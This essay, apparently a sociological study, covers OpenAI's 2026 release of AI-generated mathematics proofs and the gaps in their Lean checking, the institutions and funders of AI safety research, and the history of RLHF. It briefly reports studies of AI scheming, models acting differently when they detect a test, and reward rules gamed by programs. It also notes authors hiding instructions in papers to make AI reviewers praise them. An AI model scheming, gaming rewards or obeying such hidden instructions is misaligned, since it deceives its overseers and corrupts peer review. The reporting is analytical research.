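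Some mathematicians published a protest statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. OpenAI then approached several prominent mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to form an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, all three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says the group grew out of OpenAI's response to the protest, while OpenAI's announcement mentions only internal discussions about how fast the model was improving. Both accounts may be true. If Hairer's is, OpenAI cared about mathematicians' disapproval even though it did not need their permission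 to publish.

AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release such results and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, restates the old norm that authors should understand their argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. A week later, OpenAI published the results of such tests. The company wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the group's recommendations. It took the advice on how to publish but rejected the request to stop, writing that it was important to continue evaluating its internal models on mathematics.

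### What the model proved

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

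One of the manuscripts concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1. Under the Riemann hypothesis, then still unproved, they all lie on the centre line. Until October, nobody had excluded zeros from any part of the strip except a narrowing sliver at the edge. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry also rules out real parts below 1/8. The usual estimate of the number of primes below x is therefore wrong by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, that is about 10^14, compared with about 10^8 under the full hypothesis. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

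Later that month the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. A wave can pile up sharply at one instant, like ripples converging on a point, and then spread out again. The conjecture says how much smoother the wave must be when averaged over time. It implies two other central conjectures in every dimension: Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a region can be if a needle inside it can point in every direction. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025. A model found the proof of local smoothing on 18 October, and a computer-checkable version was ready the next day. OpenAI published both on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, together with a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard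 some computing problems are.

### What Lean certifies

OpenAI supplied many of its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and a proof in code, and Lean's checker accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, uses Lean mainly because new proofs can build on the large body of mathematics that other people have already put into its library, Mathlib. AI now does much of the translation into code, and Taylor gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

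Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to confirm that this statement is the one they care about. For example, someone might try to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly define "prime" as any odd number. Lean would accept a one-line proof that every even number n equals 1 + (n − 1), where both parts are odd, even though this proves nothing about primes.

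About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. Of 290 theorems with code, around 38 (about 13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but anyone who heard only that the papers came "with Lean code" could have thought that the computer had checked more than it had.

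A similar gap appeared in December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that Lean accepted one such counterexample, which is enough for a disproof. The accompanying papers also claim that there are infinitely many.

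Xena recommends several tests before relying on AI-written Lean code, partly because the checker had a bug in August. In mid-November, Xena noted that nobody had yet run these tests systematically on the October papers. Some statements are easy to inspect. An expert can read the one for the zeta function in minutes because it is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition.

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is only weak evidence that machine checking prevents errors. A single mistake led to all three withdrawals, and since 55% of the papers had no code, that mistake was more likely than not to occur in papers without code by chance.

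### Questions that a proof checker leaves open

OpenAI sought mathematicians' help, mostly for purposes other than checking proofs. Lean can do much of that checking, so if consecration in mathematics consisted only of certifying that proofs are right, a company could publish its code and ignore the profession.

In the October announcement, OpenAI described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the new results. The experts advised a different release strategy for each of the three discoveries. OpenAI had earlier promised to pay for workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI. This is OpenAI's own account of its motives, but the company's actions are consistent with that account. A 199-page proof that nobody has understood is of little use to a mathematician who wants to adapt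 its method to another problem.

The importance of a result is also a matter of judgement. Leech and colleagues note that the October papers solve 90 problems from a list of the top 500 in mathematics, but AI systems had compiled that list. They also rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal. Outsiders can see that Lean has verified a proof, but they need a mathematician like Calegari to tell them that the theorem is surprising.

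Credit is even harder to assign, because a theorem may now involve a model, the people who prompted it, the mathematicians whose methods it combined and those who later explain the proof. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) records the conclusions of 32 mathematicians who met on 22 and 23 October. They want formal proof to supplement existing practice, experts in each subject to guide the shared libraries, and people who take part in large collaborative projects to receive credit. Seven specialists in formal proof had argued along similar lines a week earlier in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They welcome AI in mathematics but warn that a rushed attempt to put everything into Lean would be more likely to do lasting damage than good.

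Machine checking now partly determines whether a proof is correct, but mathematicians retain authority over the other questions. Bourdieu's theory predicts that they will now insist on the value of what they still control. They may be right that it is valuable, but the theory cannot determine whether they are.

### New rules and proposals for judging research

The clearest rule changes came from theoretical computer science, a neighbouring field that also works by proof. STOC, one of its leading conferences, adopted experimental rules for 2027 that limit each author to five submissions and require each paper to have a video in which an author explains the work.

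The Harvard CMSA report makes suggestions about reviewing and hiring that mathematics departments could act on immediately. It recommends changing academic incentives because the relative merits of different kinds of scholarly work are changing quickly. It also recommends that publication formats accommodate databases, interactive work and exposition.

In Bourdieu's terms, these rules are attempts to change what earns credit. Proving a new theorem used to be enough, because whoever proved it had to understand it. Now that a model can supply the proof, the rules separately reward understanding, a resource that trained researchers have and a newcomer with access to a model may lack.

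A simpler explanation, that the committees had too much to read, could account for the limit of five papers per author but not for the demand for understanding. The videos create more work because somebody has to watch them, and the Harvard recommendations say the changes may temporarily add to the burden on faculty.

That reason need not be a struggle over prestige. Departments hire people to teach, supervise and have ideas, and they used to treat published theorems as evidence that a candidate could do so. If that evidence has become unreliable, a sensible department will look for better evidence, whatever its members' interests. A video may also help reviewers catch mistakes, since an author who can't explain a step may not have checked it. The treatment of papers with complete Lean proofs could help distinguish these motives. A committee worried only about errors could exempt such papers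 from the video requirement, while one that wanted to reward understanding would still require a video.

Younger researchers have the most to lose from a change in what earns recognition. Established professors built their reputations when proofs were scarce, while a student who began in 2025 has little work from that period. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, lists damage to careers and the work of checking the results among the burdens that the October release placed on other people. The Harvard report calls on universities and funding agencies to prioritize training and funding students and early-career mathematicians.

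### What OpenAI gained

In Bourdieu's example, physicists who announced discoveries in the newspapers risked rejection by their professional journal. Mathematicians had no comparable penalty for OpenAI, which posted its papers on the software site GitHub and did not need a journal to accept them. According to a reader's comment on *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), the mathematician Bryna Kra objected to "math by tweet and math by press release". By the next day, OpenAI's post about the release had 15.2 million views, far more than the number of mathematicians able to judge the papers.

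This wider audience heard about a model as well as a set of theorems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays the company's statement that a single AI agent, working from a single prompt, produced almost all of the results. OpenAI put the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Anyone with the expertise can check a published theorem without access to the model, but nobody outside the company can check how the model found it. OpenAI released the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

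Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies, complained that the report of the method was too vague to pass peer review and that outsiders could not tell whether the system would work well outside mathematics. He also wrote, wrongly, that the failure rate was unknown. OpenAI had said that it gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made progress on roughly 9% and fully solved about 6%. The rest of the complaint is fair, but it concerns the company's account of its product, not the theorems. In early November, two months after the company's first advances, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) also complained that its lack of transparency was still causing problems.

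Praise from mathematicians helps OpenAI because the public can't tell a hard problem from an easy one. On a page about its solution to a problem posed by Paul Erdős, OpenAI quotes the combinatorialist Noga Alon, who calls the result "an outstanding achievement" and says that every mathematician in the area had thought about the problem. The same page advertises free ChatGPT Pro for academic researchers. This is close to what Bourdieu meant by conversion, since a competent peer's praise for a theorem appears beside an offer of the product. How much money the praise brings in is unknown. Even without it, the number of problems solved might have impressed customers just as much.

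OpenAI also controls the means of doing this kind of mathematics. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each result cost between $100 and $1,000. Many universities could afford that, but their mathematicians couldn't repeat the work in October because they lacked access to the model, which OpenAI said it was working to release. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a programme that is giving 100,000 researchers, at academic institutions the company selects, free use of its leading models.

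## The forums, fellowships and funders of AI safety research

The first AI safety researchers had no prizes, journals or university departments of their own, unlike the mathematicians whose approval OpenAI sought in 2026. The AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work internally, compares the academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

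Safety researchers built their own places to publish, train and find funding. Bourdieu's work suggests that the result may be restricted production, in which researchers work mainly for one another, or patronage, in which they work for the few donors who pay them.

### Why safety research grew outside the universities

Modern alignment research grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Many prominent researchers say they joined the field because of his writings, which include a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction. A few established academics took up the subject over the next decade or so. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, whatever the harm to everything else. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley.

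Universities were later also at a disadvantage in computing power and pay. Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 graphics chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. The average doctoral stipend in computer science was about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. Some safety researchers joined companies, which have the best models but review what their employees publish. Others founded non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which offer more freedom than a company and more money than a university.

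Much of the stigma has since gone. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, where plenty of students want to study it.

### How a newcomer gains standing

A newcomer can start on LessWrong, a public forum popular with rationalists, a community of people interested in reasoning better. Many alignment researchers read it. The Alignment Forum, a smaller and more selective offshoot, opened in 2018. Shortly before the offshoot's third anniversary, its *Welcome & FAQ!* reported about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments by several hundred researchers.

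Forum members can post and comment without approval, and their votes count towards the Forum's own score for a piece of writing. To join, a researcher must first earn "significant trust" from existing members. The site's advice is to post a lot of great alignment content on LessWrong, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator says the main test is whether they would reliably promote the person's comments. The moderator finds it harder to say what makes a comment helpful.

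Non-members can also submit work to the Alignment Forum. According to the Forum's instructions, submissions are visible on LessWrong at once, and moderators decide within three days whether to accept them for the Forum.

Bourdieu's first sign of a field's autonomy is that its members set their own criteria, and the membership rule is a clear example. Existing members admit people they trust, and a job at OpenAI or a chair at Oxford is not enough to get in. But if the members all share a mistaken view of what counts as good work, this way of choosing new members could preserve it for a long time.

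The rule also shuts out people with relevant expertise. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, an interpretability researcher describes applying twice in 2020 and never hearing back about the first application. The next year the researcher and a colleague finished summarizing 70 papers on interpretable machine learning. The Forum published the summaries under both names, but the researcher could not reply to comments. In August 2021 the Forum made it easier for non-members to submit work, but warned that its membership would not grow quickly. According to a comment on the Forum, membership is limited so that researchers can trust that everything there will interest them, even if the site misses some good work. Academic journals make the same trade-off, but they usually tell authors why they rejected their work.

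Fellowships are another way into the field. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer describes admission as nearly as competitive as Harvard's. An employer who sees MATS on an application learns that the selectors chose this person over many others, regardless of what the person learned there. Someone would have to compare applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed to separate the value of the training from the value of the selection.

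Knowing people in the field helps too. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a new research team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone familiar than "a random person from the internet". Bourdieu calls such connections social capital, and they favour people who already live near other safety researchers, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area.

How useful this standing can be elsewhere depends on the kind of work. Technical researchers move between non-profits and companies. For example, the founder and several researchers of METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, came from frontier labs. Field-builders, who recruit and organise others, have fewer options. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that such work offers relatively weak career capital outside AI safety. *Now What*, a post by an insider,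 adds that the research would not get done if everybody recruited other people.

### How recruitment and research reinforce each other

In work published in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied these institutions as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked, they examined four sites: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge strengthen each other.

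Such a cycle might begin with a forecast that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years, which makes a safety career look urgent. A careers adviser passes the forecast to a student, who takes a job in the field and posts research on the forums. Forecasters use the research in their next predictions, and donors offer a prize for the best argument about those predictions. In Bourdieu's terms the prize is an act of consecration, though Ahmed's team did not build its study on his theory. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* summarises the culture the team described as a preoccupation with unlikely but enormous harms, such as human extinction, alongside the promise of unimaginable benefits.

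A cycle like this would work the same way whether the forecasts were right or wrong. Medical schools also recruit students, teach them what counts as evidence and give prizes to their own graduates. The description is a criticism only if the cycle keeps out people who could show that the community is mistaken.

Some researchers quoted in Transformer worry about studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developers do not share. They compare these studies to experiments of fifty years ago that seemed to show apes learning language. They argue that researchers who already fear rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, and that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers. Specialists in language processing have a related complaint about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to trace the calculations inside a model.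 They say the newcomers tend to rediscover existing methods because they seldom engage with mainstream conferences.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. This is a serious charge of groupthink, but it comes from a prominent safety researcher, so people in the field evidently can attack a favoured subject in public. The subject's position was not secure either. In the same week that Transformer's article appeared, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its own mechanistic interpretability work.

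Bourdieu's argument for trusting science depends on competitors checking one another's results, and there is little evidence on how often safety researchers do this. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite such checks could be as high as 28%. The measure is also harsh, because other researchers have rarely had time to replicate a new result when the paper announcing it is published. A fairer study would look at what other researchers did with each result over the following two years.

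### The case for bypassing peer review

Safety researchers have good reasons to avoid academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and compared three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they don't have time to write.

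Conference reviewers read dense technical papers without pay, and some overworked academics now have ChatGPT do the reviewing. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has condemned the practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to make an AI reviewer praise the work. A specialist's careful forum comment the day after a paper appears may well be worth more than a review written by ChatGPT.

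The rest of machine learning has partly abandoned formal publication too. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, says people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter already. Posting work without waiting for a journal therefore does little to set safety researchers apart.

In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities usually gave for avoiding academic venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. By Bourdieu's reasoning, the first reason is the most worrying, because collaborators have less reason than competitors to attack each other's work.

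Some members of the community want to restore formal review. The founders of a planned journal write in *An Alignment Journal* that existing journals and conferences serve only parts of alignment research, and that reviewers have too little incentive to do the job.

### Whether the donors are patrons

American federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, so most safety organisations turn to private donors. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with the money available. The most prominent is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Soon afterwards, the publication Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported that Coefficient had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with "navigating transformative AI".

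In Bourdieu's history, patrons lost their hold over writers once writers could find buyers elsewhere. The comparable question for AI safety is whether a researcher can go to another donor after one turns them down.

A LessWrong user compiled a dataset of 323 events in AI safety research from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, papers and the founding of organisations. Each entry has a date, an organisation, a research direction, a source and the compiler's degree of confidence. The grants that the compiler could list individually total $763.6 million.

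| Kind of funder | Listed grants | Share | Largest funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $415.4 million | 54% | Open Philanthropy, $176.8 million; Survival and Flourishing Fund, $144.0 million |
| Government | $339.0 million | 44% | UK AI Security Institute, $159.0 million; Britain's research agency ARIA, $74.0 million |
| Companies | $9.2 million | 1% | AI Safety Fund, $9.2 million |

Philanthropists supplied nearly all the money for AI safety research until governments began to set up safety institutes in 2023. The compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropic money around then.

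This conclusion depends heavily on what one counts. Several government entries are budgets for the next four or five years, while most of the philanthropic entries are grants already made. Open Philanthropy's annual totals add up to $304.5 million, and using them instead of its listed grants would raise the philanthropic total to about $543 million. Open Philanthropy's totals stop in 2024, so they omit most of the $205 million that Transformer reported. Donors may still be giving more than governments.

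The dataset has other weaknesses. Its compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones, which accounts for part of the growth in events. It has no separate field for grant recipients, so it is hard to tell whether most organisations of a certain kind depend on a single donor. Even so, the figures show that safety researchers have more possible funders than in 2020.

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund stopped making payments, and some recipients had to give money back. The fund had pledged about $160 million at its launch. The compiler could identify $18.7 million in AI safety grants that it made before the collapse.

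It is harder to establish whether donors decide what researchers study. The dataset lists only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, yet the subject has attracted a great deal of research, which suggests that researchers don't simply follow the grants. But companies employ many interpretability researchers, and general grants to an organisation can also pay for this work.

Safety research looks like restricted production in how researchers judge it, but its funding looks more like patronage. Peers and donors differ when researchers admire a project that no donor will support. A theorist can carry on with little money, much as Flaubert could. Someone who wants to run experiments on a leading model needs computing power and the developer's permission, which the admiration of peers doesn't provide.

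### Eyal and Thieser's space between fields

Describing AI safety in terms of restricted production or patronage assumes that safety researchers form a distinct group. Gil Eyal of Columbia University and Anna Thieser doubt that they do, and argue that AI safety lies in a space between fields.

Eyal set out the general idea in "Spaces Between Fields", a chapter of *Bourdieu and Historical Analysis*. He describes the edge of a field as a zone wide enough to work in, whereas sociologists often picture it as a line that the field's members defend. People in this zone draw resources from several fields without fully obeying the rules of any, and they benefit from connecting groups that would struggle to deal directly with each other. A policy institute, for example, might combine professors' credentials, donors' money and former officials' contacts without answering fully to any of these groups.

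Eyal and Thieser apply this idea in *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a conference paper from August 2026 that combines three studies.

One study of selected technical experiments identifies four methods researchers use to make speculative risks tangible. They look for behavioural signatures, such as a model acting differently when it appears to detect a test. They build microcosms, small artificial settings that stand in for a future situation. They offer existence proofs, in which a single case shows that a behaviour can occur. They also run stress tests, which put a system under extreme conditions.

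Another study maps co-authorship and finds that people with hybrid credentials connect academia and industry. In Bourdieu's terms, these people convert capital by giving companies academic credibility and universities access to industry.

In March 2025 Eyal and Thieser presented the remaining study, an analysis of 168 job advertisements from the 80,000 Hours website, according to Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025). Employers wanted candidates who combined opposite qualities: academic rigour and industrial innovation, independent thought and teamwork, technical skill and a talent for communication. The jobs contained a similar tension, because employees would help to advance AI while reducing its risks.

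Eyal and Thieser call the whole arrangement a trading zone, where universities, companies, non-profits and governments exchange resources without having to agree on what they are doing. Vagueness about what "safety" means helps these exchanges. A company may understand it as product quality, a university as a research problem and a government as national security, and all three can hire the same person. Eyal and Thieser argue that this ambiguity is productive and defines the space, and they reject the view that it is a sign of immaturity or deception.

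They chose the experiments and publications for a purpose, so the samples can show how the space works but not how common each practice is. All the advertisements came from one careers site with ties to effective altruism. Employers advertising for software engineers and hospital managers also ask for independent people who work well in teams, and a comparison with other occupations would show whether safety employers ask for more contradictory qualities than most.

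Academic AI research as a whole has a similar structure. For *The Benefits of Being Between (Many) Fields* (2025), Berman, Williams and Cohen interviewed 90 academics in AI research networks in Britain, the United States and Australia. They found the area uncertain and unstable, with no shared definition of AI, and argue that researchers deliberately keep the definition loose so they can move between disciplines and sectors. Because there is no formal qualification, people gain legitimacy from organisations respected in many fields and from applied work that can satisfy a government funder, an industrial partner and an academic journal at once.

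If this is right, Eyal and Thieser may have described a feature of AI research as a whole. But Berman and colleagues chose people from interdisciplinary networks, who are likely to work across boundaries. The Alignment Forum and MATS also give safety researchers a standing specific to safety, and these academics had no equivalent.

### The dispute with AI ethics over which harms count

AI ethics researchers study harms such as biased software, intrusive surveillance and decisions that people cannot appeal against. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which would include work on bias and privacy. In practice, they argue, safety researchers often reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. They point out that this boundary influences who reads whose work, which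 research people take seriously and whom politicians consult as experts.

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli see almost the opposite problem. Drawing on the older discipline of safety science, they argue that "safety" in AI has already expanded to cover less severe harms and quite different kinds of harm.

Each camp also argues against the other's priorities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the ethics camp's complaint as the distraction argument, that attention to unlikely disasters takes money and talent away from people whom AI already harms, many of them in marginalised groups. Safety researchers reply with the scoping argument, that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for an engineer to build into a system.

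Bourdieu would expect a fight over the field's boundary, because whoever draws it decides whose skills are worth most. A disagreement about facts could produce the same fight. Someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of causing human extinction will rank problems differently from someone who puts the chance near zero, even if neither cares about prestige.

To measure the division, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, followed by a check with a language model, and kept 6,442 papers. Then they looked at which authors had written papers together. Of safety researchers' links, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and for ethics researchers the figure was 68.2%. For every 1,000 links between two safety researchers, these percentages imply about 361 links across the divide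 and 773 between two ethics researchers. The share of all links that stay inside one camp is then

(1000 + 773) / (1000 + 773 + 361) = 0.831

or 83.1%, the study's main result. Some of this would happen by chance. Each link has two ends, and safety researchers occupy 2,361 of the 4,268 ends, or 55.3%. If authors paired up without regard to camp, the expected share would be

0.553² + 0.447² ≈ 0.51

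The real share is far above that, and the study's randomised tests also rule out chance as the explanation. A few authors and papers provide most of the contact, and 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections.

The calculation allows only two categories, however, and Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of the 4,564 authors in their network as mixed because their papers matched keywords from both lists. The calculation must either omit these people or assign them to a camp. The size of this group supports *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, in which Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas call the division between safety and ethics a false binary. The study also excludes preprints and forum posts, where much safety research appears. And researchers in any speciality write mostly with others in it, so the 83.1% figure indicates separation but not hostility.

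In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked at what researchers wrote about the other camp. They gathered 3,555 papers, including preprints from safety laboratories, and sorted the 3,536 with available text into four modes of engagement.

| Mode | How a paper treats the other camp | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Leaves its arguments largely alone | 3,373 |
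| Compartmentalised coexistence | Places its concerns alongside its own without examining the disagreements | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Faces the disagreements and works on shared problems | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Tries to discredit it | 32 |

A language model sorted 95.4% of the papers into the disengagement group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring cannot detect a refusal. It would put a paper about making image recognition more reliable in the same group, though such a paper has little reason to discuss the politics of AI ethics. The model's scores agreed only modestly with the researchers' until the researchers revised some of their own after reading its explanations.

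Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other camp (1.48% against 0.34%). Bourdieu's theory could explain this, since it holds that people with fewer resources have more to gain from attacking the established order. But the percentages represent only about 26 and 6 papers, and some ethics researchers come from traditions where articles criticizing other people's assumptions are normal. The two camps engage each other most directly on whose values an AI system should follow.

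Researchers also differ over what counts as evidence. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. Technical researchers tended to value studies of human subjects less than others did, and they worked across disciplines less often. This fits Bourdieu's claim that a dispute over method is also a dispute over whose resources count. But the biggest obstacles researchers reported were a lack of time, money and participants, which would discourage such studies even if everyone valued them.

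### How to tell a field from a space between fields

In a field, a good reputation among peers should count with nearly every employer, as a mathematician's does at any university. In a space between fields, a university, a company and a government should value the same work differently, because each applies its own standards. Someone could test this by comparing a sample of safety papers' scores on the Alignment Forum with their conference acceptances, their grants and the jobs their authors later got. Widely different rankings would support Eyal and Thieser's reading, while similar rankings would favour a field, although everyone might also be recognising good work independently.

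Careers offer further evidence, because a field normally has a recognised way in and people who leave it lose some of their standing. Eyal and Thieser's account predicts that the most influential people will keep combining credentials from several worlds, and that no single qualification will replace that combination.

Penalties may be the most telling sign of how much power the community has over its members. It has little if a safety researcher can ignore every objection from other safety researchers and still get an equally good job at a company or in government.

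At present Bourdieu's model describes the Alignment Forum well, because members there set the criteria and withhold recognition from people with impressive jobs elsewhere. Eyal and Thieser's account better describes the labour market, where employers with different aims compete for the same people and control the models and salaries. This could change. SSRC's *How Interdisciplinarity Works* explains that a space between disciplines rarely becomes an autonomous discipline, though sociology itself began in such a space. If publication in the planned alignment journal comes to matter equally to universities, companies and donors, AI safety will have moved closer to becoming an autonomous discipline.

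## RLHF and interpretability: safety research that mainstream AI took up

Safety researchers built their own forums and fellowships, but two of their subjects, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and interpretability, have spread far beyond them. RLHF trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Companies took it up because it improved their products, and it is now a standard step in making a commercial chatbot. Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, had much less commercial use and spread among researchers partly through Anthropic's example.

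### How a model learns from human judgements

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. Somebody has to write the rule that gives the reward, which is easy for a video game with a score but hard for a task like cleaning a table. A program may also satisfy a careless rule without doing what its designer wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, linked this difficulty to worries about AI systems whose objectives conflict with human values. They worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and one of them, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic.

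The method learns the reward rule from people's choices. A program controls a simulated robot or plays a video game. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network, called the reward model, learns to score clips so that the scores predict these choices, while the program practises to earn higher scores. People keep judging clips throughout training, which stops the program from exploiting mistakes in an outdated reward model.

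The reward model uses the same Bradley–Terry formula that Chatbot Arena uses to rank AI systems. If clips A and B have total predicted rewards R(A) and R(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

When A's total is one point higher, this comes to e/(e + 1), or about 73%. Training reduces a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the choice the person made. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, so surprising choices change the network most. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes no matter how obvious the better clip is.

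The method needed human judgements on less than 1% of the program's activity. Contractors usually spent three to five seconds on each comparison, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

RLHF began partly outside safety research. Christiano and colleagues cite more than a dozen earlier papers on learning from human ratings or preferences, and describe their main contribution as making the approach work with large neural networks on harder tasks.

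### From video games to paying customers

OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet. Such a model may respond to a question with more questions, since that is how many web pages continue. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

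1. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings. This step used 33,000 prompts.
3. The model answers another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

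The team called the resulting models InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. For the largest model, the first and third steps of the extra training took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was better value than training a larger model.

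The effects on safety were mixed. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, but it was no less biased. It also usually followed harmful instructions, and when a prompt asked for toxic text, its answers were more toxic than GPT-3's.

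The judges in this study were about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They followed guidelines from OpenAI's researchers, and most of the prompts came from customers trying out the company's models. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model with the preferences of these groups, and do not claim these were the right people to choose. In Bourdieu's terms, the criterion of success was heteronomous, because it came largely from the market rather than from other safety researchers.

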